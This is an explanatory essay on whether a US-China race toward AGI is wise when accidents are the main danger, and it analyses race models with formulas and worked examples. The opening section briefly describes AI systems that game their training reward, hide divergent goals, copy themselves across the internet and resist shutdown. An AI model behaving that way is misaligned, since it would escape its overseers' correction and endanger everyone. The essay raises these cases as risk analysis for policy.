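# Why a US-China race to build advanced AI may be ill-advised when accidents are the main danger

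## Why accidents change the case for racing

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and executives describe the rivalry between them as a race, a contest in which each side hurries because finishing first is worth more than finishing second. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people and which some researchers expect soon after AGI. In 2024, a commission that reports to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

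The usual reason for hurrying is fear of what the rival would do with the prize. Some writers believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all others, and a state that believes this has good reason to get there before an enemy does. But suppose the main danger lies in a mistake by the people who build the system, or in behaviour of the system that they did not foresee. Then a state can hurt itself by hurrying, whoever wins. The argument has four premises:

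1. The main danger of advanced AI is accident: its builders' own error, or behaviour of the system that they could not predict.
2. The harm from such an accident would reach everyone, including the state that built the system.
3. Care takes time.
4. A race makes each side trade care for speed.

If all four premises hold, a race raises the chance of a disaster that would harm both the winner and the loser. They do not show that racing is always a mistake, because a state might knowingly accept some extra risk of disaster to keep a rival from winning. The premises do not quantify that risk.

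Rendall and colleagues base the claim about accidents on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers meant. Developers train such systems partly by reward, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers can also see what a system does in training but learn little about why, so two systems with different goals can behave alike in the laboratory and differently outside it. A superintelligent system could ruin people without malice, as a by-product of using up resources they need.

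Nobody knows how likely this is. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reported in *Time* in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, from high-level machine intelligence. These are opinions, and they were formed before the present generation of systems existed. Some political scientists emphasize other concerns. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) collects conflicting views on whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI, and on whether AGI would mainly put destructive power into more hands. One contributor, James Fearon, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that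 is hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, is not necessarily improbable.

The claim that the harm would reach everyone is the hardest of the four to accept, because most accidents do only local harm. It requires failures that spread, such as a system that copies itself across the internet and resists attempts to shut it down. The claims about time and speed are easier to accept. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster than developing it safely, and that a race would cut the time left for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and encourage secrecy that makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

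### The crowd on thin ice

In a classic arms race, the danger is what the rival does on purpose. Grace describes two enemies who both spend money on weapons without either gaining on the other, yet whichever stops first loses. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by continuing to arm whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, applies the idea to American and Chinese military AI, arguing that both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other.

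Grace thinks the arms race comparison is misleading because one side in a classic arms race could in theory get ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She instead compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go for it. His sprint endangers him as much as it endangers Bob, so it is a shared hazard, meaning a danger that one side creates by rushing and that all sides suffer.

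Grace lists several factors that determine whether the sprint is foolish: how much safer it is to go slowly, how much one party's care protects the others, whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster, how much the danger grows as more people run, and how others respond. Between two rivals, the response matters a great deal. If Bob has already set off and his weight alone will break the ice, standing still saves nobody. The comparison is persuasive as long as Bob has not made up his mind, which is why Grace puts so much hope in talks, commitments and regulation.

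Companies and governments are plainly hurrying to build advanced AI, but that does not settle whether they should. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. In her older analogy, chess champions can compete fiercely at chess even when all the prizes go to winners at checkers. In her newer one, several cities each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horse holds treasure or enemy agents. Seeing its neighbours do this is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

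### Accident, misuse and structure

The argument depends on the distinction between accident risk and misuse risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe as the field's prevailing way of dividing AI risks. Misuse risk is the chance that someone deliberately uses a working system to do harm, for instance by faking a video for political ends. Accident risk is the chance of unintended harm, either from human error or from a system behaving in ways its builders did not predict. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings.

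Zwetsloot and Dafoe find the pair too narrow, because both categories look only at the last step before the harm. They add a third, structural risk, which arises from the circumstances and incentives in which people build and use a technology. On one interpretation of the First World War, European railway timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring on and widen the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about this.)

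Structural pressures such as competition can also produce what looks like a plain accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident because nobody meant any harm, but more or better engineers would have removed only part of the cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

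A race to build advanced AI creates competitive pressure that makes an accident more likely. Within a country, legislatures, courts and regulators can relieve such pressure by imposing the same rules on every competitor. No authority has that power over both the United States and China.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes a similar case, the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect called vortex ring state, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The two cases are good evidence that haste reduces safety, but neither Uber nor the Osprey programme was racing a foreign power, so they don't show whether rivalry between states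 causes such haste.

Skipping tests is negligence, and some people object to calling the result an accident. In the debate under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and that people do blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage suits the argument about racing better, since that argument predicts carelessness under competitive pressure. The boundaries between the categories are also loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, another forum post, treats structural risk as overlapping with accidents and misuse.

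Richard Danzig made the military version of this argument a year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He wrote it for the American national security establishment. Armed forces seek technological superiority partly because it deters enemies, but Danzig points out that deterrence reduces attacks, not accidents. Superiority may even lead to more accidents, because new technology soon spreads to states whose safety standards are likely to be less ambitious and less well funded. Based on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, he expects the American establishment to "lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions. He thinks the usual remedy, keeping a person in the loop of the machine's operations, has little and declining benefit.

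Danzig accepts the reasons for pursuing superiority and does not ask the United States to abandon it. He asks the armed forces to plan for their own accidents, design systems that recover from failure, and help opponents keep control of their own systems. A pathogen, computer virus or AI system that another country releases by mistake could do as much harm in the United States as abroad. Helping opponents in this way would be counterproductive in a classic arms race, where one side gains from the other's mishaps.

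### When arming is rational

The general case for racing is that arming is sometimes the right choice. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) judges a build-up by whether it is the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's surroundings require a build-up, arming is its best policy, even after accounting for the risk of war. A build-up that suits those surroundings badly leaves the state less safe, and these are the races Glaser considers dangerous. Restraint can also be a mistake. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* gives the example of the 1930s, when France, Britain and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

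Glaser concluded that arming went against the security interests of nearly all the states in his historical cases. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, lists the cases as the German navy from 1898, the German army from 1912, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. Pankratz found the reasoning sound but doubted that such examples can guide policy in the present, because they assume great powers of roughly equal standing. That doubt is weaker for the United States and China now than it was in 2004.

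The case for racing depends heavily on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024) argues in *Fear Factor* that a greedy state should be deterred with stronger forces and clear resolve. An insecure state poses a harder problem, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and may provoke it to arm in turn. Rendall and colleagues doubt, based on China's public statements and behavior, that it is racing to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. *In defense of the arms races that end arms races*, a forum essay, argues separately that starting a race may make sense for a side that would win by starting now, provided that a nastier race is inevitable later. A government would need to be confident of both conditions, but it is unlikely to have much evidence for either in advance.

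Accidents fit into Glaser's framework, but they add a source of harm. As Scharre explains Glaser's reasoning, weakening a rival is not in itself bad for the state that does it; the harm comes from the rival's reaction. A state that rushes to build dangerous AI can be harmed even if its rival does nothing. A battleship race carried hardly any risk of this kind. A rational state may still accept the risk if it fears losing enough.

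Scharre denies that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. The two countries arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since they are roughly comparable in capability and shape their defence policies around each other, but they don't meet the spending condition. Bloomberg Government estimated US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

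That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is six years old, leaves out China, and measures the level of spending, while Wallace's definition is based on the rate of growth. Most AI investment comes from private companies, and most of it goes into things other than weapons, so a definition based on military budgets would exclude it however fast it grew.

Even if the competition is not really an arms race, Scharre thinks the belief that it is one can lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. He had already written in Foreign Affairs (2019) that rushing to deploy unsafe systems is a greater danger to each country than falling behind. Accidents are common in armed forces, and accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among American servicemembers from 2006 to 2020. Scharre grants that commanders have a reason to be careful, because they want weapons that work and that they can control.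 But he does not trust slow procurement to ensure enough care. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment and still went into production before its first test flight.

Scharre means failures of unreliable military software when he writes about accidents, and in 2019 he dismissed the fear of a robot uprising. His version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence. Such accidents would also threaten the winner of the race less than a superintelligence would, unless one escalated into a war.

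### The break-even test

How much extra risk should a state accept to improve its chance of coming first? A simple calculation of expected value makes the question exact. Score a side's own safe success as 1 and a disaster as 0. The rival's safe success scores 1 − e, where e is enmity: how much worse a side thinks a rival's safe success is than its own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Let w be the side's chance of winning, p the risk of disaster if it wins, and r the risk of disaster if the rival wins. The expected score is

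w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − r)(1 − e)

and a side races if this comes out larger when it races than when it is careful. The first term covers the futures in which the side wins and nothing goes wrong, and the second covers those in which the rival does.

In an example with invented numbers, racing lifts w from 0.4 to 0.7, and the risk of disaster when the side is careful is 5%. Both sides always run the same risk, so r equals p and the formula simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − e(1 − w)), the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average worth of what follows. At e = 0.5, going carefully scores 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and racing scores (1 − p) × 0.85. The two are equal when p is about 22%. This is the break-even risk, above which racing is worth less to a side than going carefully.

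| Enmity (e) | Score when careful | Score when racing | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | (1 − p) × 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.836 | (1 − p) × 0.94 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | (1 − p) × 0.85 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.380 | (1 − p) × 0.70 | 46% |

A side with no enmity toward its rival should accept no added danger, while a side with complete enmity should accept nearly even odds of disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival, echoing the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". If the disaster is human extinction, an official at the bottom of the table, where e = 1, has to believe that a rival's safe success would be as bad as extinction.

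A classic arms race is the special case in which p and r are both zero. Racing is then worthwhile whenever it improves a side's odds of winning and that side minds losing at all. When accidents are possible, the answer depends on how much racing improves those odds and how much the side minds losing.

The example favors racing in one respect, because it assumes the rival lets its own chances fall. Suppose instead that the rival speeds up too, so that w drops back to 0.4, and that the risk is 15% and e is 0.5. Racing then scores about 0.60, down from about 0.72 with an unresponsive rival and below the 0.665 that the side would have scored by going carefully.

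Other assumptions favour racing more than the example does. If haste endangers only the hasty side's own project, and r stays at 5%, the break-even risk rises a little, to 13% at e = 0.2 and 25% at e = 0.5. If the rival is already racing, as in the case where Bob is already running, and its haste alone sets the risk for both, being careful does not reduce the risk, and any improvement in w is worth having as long as e is above zero. If the rival is the more dangerous developer, as some Americans say of China, r is larger than p, which also favours racing.

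Danzig argues in his report that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of new military technologies. This makes it hard to set policy with such a test, because a government that cannot tell a 10% risk from a 30% one does not know whether the risk is above or below a 22% break-even point. The risk can also change while a government tries to measure it, because developers choose how much care to take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built their 2013 model of an AI race around that choice.

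## A model of developers racing to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest among n teams that each want to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

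Precautions therefore slow a team down. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.2, so it loses to a less able team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 80%, instead of the 40% it would have been if the more cautious team had won.

The teams value the outcomes as in the break-even test, so a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to them. But each team now sets its own risk at the same time as its rivals, whereas the test took the risk as a given number.

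The ceiling µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, most gaps in capability are too wide to close this way, and a team has little reason to try. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able and the least careful one wins, so they all end up taking no precautions.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

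The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched to the other shop would sit alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

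Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Such teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s. The value of s follows in five steps:

1. If every team takes the same precautions, the most capable one wins, so each team has a 1/n chance of winning.
2. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
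3. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain from cutting the corner is therefore ε × es/µ.
4. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, teams never gain by cutting corners, so they all choose total safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

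For two teams with µ = 1 and complete enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team has a one in four chance of winning safely. If both took full precautions, each would have a one in two chance, so racing halves each team's chance of winning safely. But neither would keep taking full precautions, because either could gain by taking slightly fewer than the other. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the classic arms race, except that the teams choose how much care to take instead of whether to arm.

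### What teams know about one another

In the second version, each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's. It chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous. The overall chance of disaster is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as µ is below en − e + 1. For larger µ it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

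In the third version, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. Suppose their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If both start with full precautions, the weaker team can overtake by cutting some of its precautions, the stronger team responds by cutting some of its own, and so on. They stop when the stronger team's safety is 0.6 and the weaker team's is 0.3. Both then score 0.2, and the more capable team wins the tie. The weaker team could still overtake by cutting slightly more, but it would gain nothing. It would have a 30% chance of safe success, worth 0.3 to it, and letting the other team win is also worth 0.3, because that gives a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

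In general, the winner's safety is Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. In a dead heat it is zero. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

if µ is below e. If µ is larger, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), which is added to the rest.

The table shows what the three sets of formulas give when µ = 1. The percentages are arithmetic from the formulas, not forecasts.

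| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column because it raises the value of winning. Adding rivals raises the risk because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, but gains just as much from skipping them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result in a model where companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

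Knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. If two teams with complete enmity know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, a team at the very top of the range still chooses 0.5, but any weaker team chooses a lower level. If both teams know both capabilities, a team with a close rival feels pressure that it would not feel without that knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from knowing something true.

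Ignorance is always safest in the model, but whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on µ. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, full openness is safer, as the table shows. At µ = 2, the risk is 19% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know everyone's. With complete enmity, the two risks are equal up to µ = 1, and beyond that openness is more dangerous. At µ = 10, the risk is about 1% when teams know only their own capability and 10% under openness. This is because a disaster in the first case requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, while under openness it can happen whenever two strong teams are close in capability.

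Adding teams can also make a race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend that groups merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also suggest building trust to reduce enmity, and steering research toward approaches in which skimping on safety gains little.

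In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which a team doesn't know its own capability was close to reality, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. This describes a company less well once it has built several generations of a system by similar methods.

### Openness when luck matters

The 2013 model leaves no room for luck once the teams have made their choices, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build a version for two states in which the state with the lower score can still win. Write k for a state's capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is

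exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is what the authors call decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1 in k, a state wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and more than 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. When luck plays a big part, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it has less reason to do so.

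Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less because they are far apart, or cut safety sharply because they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The 2013 warning about openness therefore applies mainly to decisive races between bitter rivals, and even there the added risk can be small. For the same enmity and µ, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49% whether or not the rivals know each other's capabilities.

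Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm from secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. They illustrate the harm from openness with the space race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned how close the contest was. They sped up a delayed programme and launched their own satellite four months later.

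The two cases show that beliefs about a rival can make a state hurry. They are weak evidence about accidents because missile counts and launch dates measure haste, not the chance of a shared disaster. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, not to test it.

Their advice is to be open early in a technology's life, when progress is uncertain, and more guarded near the end, when a small lead could decide the race. Following this advice requires an estimate of decisiveness, m, which they admit is difficult to quantify. They expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That arguably describes AI companies that keep enlarging and refining the same kind of system, but a new method could still change which company leads. A government that wrongly believes progress is certain may take risks that gain it very little.

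### When the laggard cuts corners

In the 2013 model, the weaker team is never more careful than the stronger one, but its carelessness cannot cause a disaster directly, because it loses and never switches its system on. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, drops this restriction, so either of the two competing states can cause the disaster. The states learn about a technology over many periods, and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is safer. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without danger, so both have a reason to wait.

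The enmity between the two sides and the quality of the laggard's technology determine which side takes the greater risk. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits. The leader then either waits too or deploys a safer version, so any risk comes from the leader. In this situation, the danger rises if the laggard catches up.

By contrast, a hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning deploys the most powerful system it has, and takes at least as much risk on each attempt as the leader. In one example, each attempt has an 11% chance of causing disaster. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better, and the chance would fall to 1%. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one here, whereas in the 2013 model with open capabilities a dead heat is the most dangerous race.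 The leader may also take more risk in order to finish before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among players in a laboratory.

Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. A runner even further back gives up. A third country could therefore make the race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. They warn against generalizing too much from this, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. It would also be very hard to tell in practice whether a lead was large enough to make a rival give up or only large enough to make it desperate.

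Making safety fall less steeply as performance rises can increase the overall chance of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can hold back while one is behind and use only a safer version if the laggard catches up. If research lowers that chance below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements reduce the danger, because neither state can respond by taking more risk.

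This kind of setback is less likely between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying their most dangerous systems. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or focus on making a less powerful version safe. The overall risks they report are for the safest equilibrium available, so the risk from real rivals could be higher.

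Competition can lead states to neglect safety even when a disaster would hurt only the state that caused it. The main results of *Safety Not Guaranteed* still hold in an extension that makes this assumption. The prize for winning is enough to make states take risks that leave both worse off than they would be if they could make a binding promise of restraint. The size of the harm to others still matters for judging the race.

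### How much depends on the assumptions

In all these models, a rational competitor is less careful when it has more to lose from a rival's success. The models' numbers, and some of their other conclusions, depend on assumptions that may not fit the United States and China.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, both sides may run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, and find that both states become less careful. In the simplest case, with two states ignorant of their capabilities, complete enmity, µ = 1 and no luck, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75% when the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. Being careful still slows a state down just as much, but now does only half as much to make its own victory safe.

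The race also has a single prize, which the winner keeps. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask what would happen if companies promised in advance to donate part of an enormous profit. This would make losing less bad, which is the same as lowering enmity in the 2013 formulas. If two fully hostile companies pledged half the prize to causes that both valued as highly as their own success, effective enmity would fall to 0.5, and with µ = 1 and open capabilities the risk would drop from 67% to 42%. If they valued the donations only half as much, the risk would be 52%. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided and given away, which is easier to imagine for profits than for military dominance. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

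In reality, the loser may keep developing its own AI. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limit of their model, which, like the one from 2013, stops when somebody wins. A second system built later could cause a disaster that the first one avoided, so counting only the winner's risk would underestimate the total. But if the loser can soon catch up, winning is worth less, and developers have less reason to hurry. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) replaces the single prize with profits that continue as technology advances. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies want to stop only if their rivals also stop.

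The model also assumes, for simplicity, that all teams have equal enmity. Suppose instead that two teams know each other's capabilities but one hates losing more than the other. As before, they stop cutting corners when the weaker team would rather lose than cut further, so the winner's safety depends on the weaker team's enmity. With a capability gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 if the weaker team's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if it is 1, no matter how little the leader minds losing. A leader that wants to take more care would therefore gain from making its victory less frightening to its rival.

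Rivals may also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, based on evidence that democracies are more careful about casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting. It is unclear whether democracies' greater care about casualties in war extends to accidents with new technology.

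The 2013 model also limits how bad a disaster can be: for a team with complete enmity, it is no worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. Two states each choose between pausing, which in the model is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

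- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The leader and the laggard join a pause at different values of C. If the leader would win 80% of the time at equal effort, it joins once C exceeds 0.04, while the laggard joins only once C exceeds about 3.1. This fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that a capable laggard is often harder to restrain than the leader.

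In the middle range, the obstacle is distrust, and talks or inspections could move both sides from racing to pausing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that accounting for cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. But nobody can observe C, and a government sure that its own developers would avoid a catastrophe would not accept the 15% figure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has also not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

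*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the harm from a catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. The players therefore race as if the risk did not exist, however terrible the disaster would be. The conclusions differ because they depend on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. If the danger is the same whoever goes first, waiting only helps the rival win, as in Grace's thin-ice example once Bob is running.

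Each team in the 2013 model chooses its probability of disaster. Real developers do not know theirs, and Danzig's doubts about estimating such risks apply here too. A team that overrates its precautions will be more dangerous than it intends, even if it follows the equilibrium strategy exactly.

Finally, the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot react to each other. Real rivals can watch each other, reward restraint and punish haste, which may reverse the model's lesson about secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result, hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep advancing no faster than safety work allows.

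## Repeated races in theory and in the laboratory

When rivals choose their speed repeatedly, whether they can keep the race safe depends mostly on how large the risk is and how soon each side learns what the other has done.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of development steps. A safe player pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player skips them and moves at a higher speed s, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is p for a player that is always unsafe, and half that for one that is unsafe half the time. The faster player earns more at every step and takes a large prize at the end.

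The model is evolutionary, so players tend to copy whoever earns more instead of calculating their best move. They belong to a population and compete in pairs. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If everybody is unsafe, the population finishes s times as fast but keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p, so it is better off safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one.

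With s = 1.5, the thresholds for p are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and gives the population the highest payoff. Above 78%, the same is true of safe play. Between the two thresholds, unsafe play takes over even though everybody would be better off playing safe. In a long race, where the steady earnings matter more than the prize, safe players and those who copy their opponent prevail at a p of 60%, because the gain from speed is too small to make up for the setback. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when competitors share the setback.

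Companies in an industry with many competitors might plausibly copy whoever does well. This description fits two governments less well, since each has only one rival to copy and can plan ahead.

### Racing, pacing and pausing

The two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, do plan ahead, and they can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a steady speed g. Each company has three main options:

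- Racing means advancing at the maximum speed, which the model sets at 1.
- Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which is less than 1.
- Pausing means not advancing at all.

A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. After a pause, the danger remains until safety catches up, because existing capabilities are still above the threshold.

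To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that racing makes a company's profit grow by 80% a year, but that a racing rival reduces this growth by 40 percentage points. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 40% a year. If both pace and safety advances at half the maximum speed, each one's profit grows by 20%. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold.

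Racing together adds 20 points of growth a year. If the yearly chance of disaster is below about 18% (a continuous rate of 0.2), both companies earn more by racing than by pacing. No threat or promise can then sustain permanent pacing, because a company that races can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the companies also discount future profits steeply enough, racing forever is the only equilibrium.

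When the yearly risk is above about 33%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company that slows from racing to pacing on its own gives up 40 points of growth, but the risk now outweighs that loss. The leader therefore gains by pacing for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

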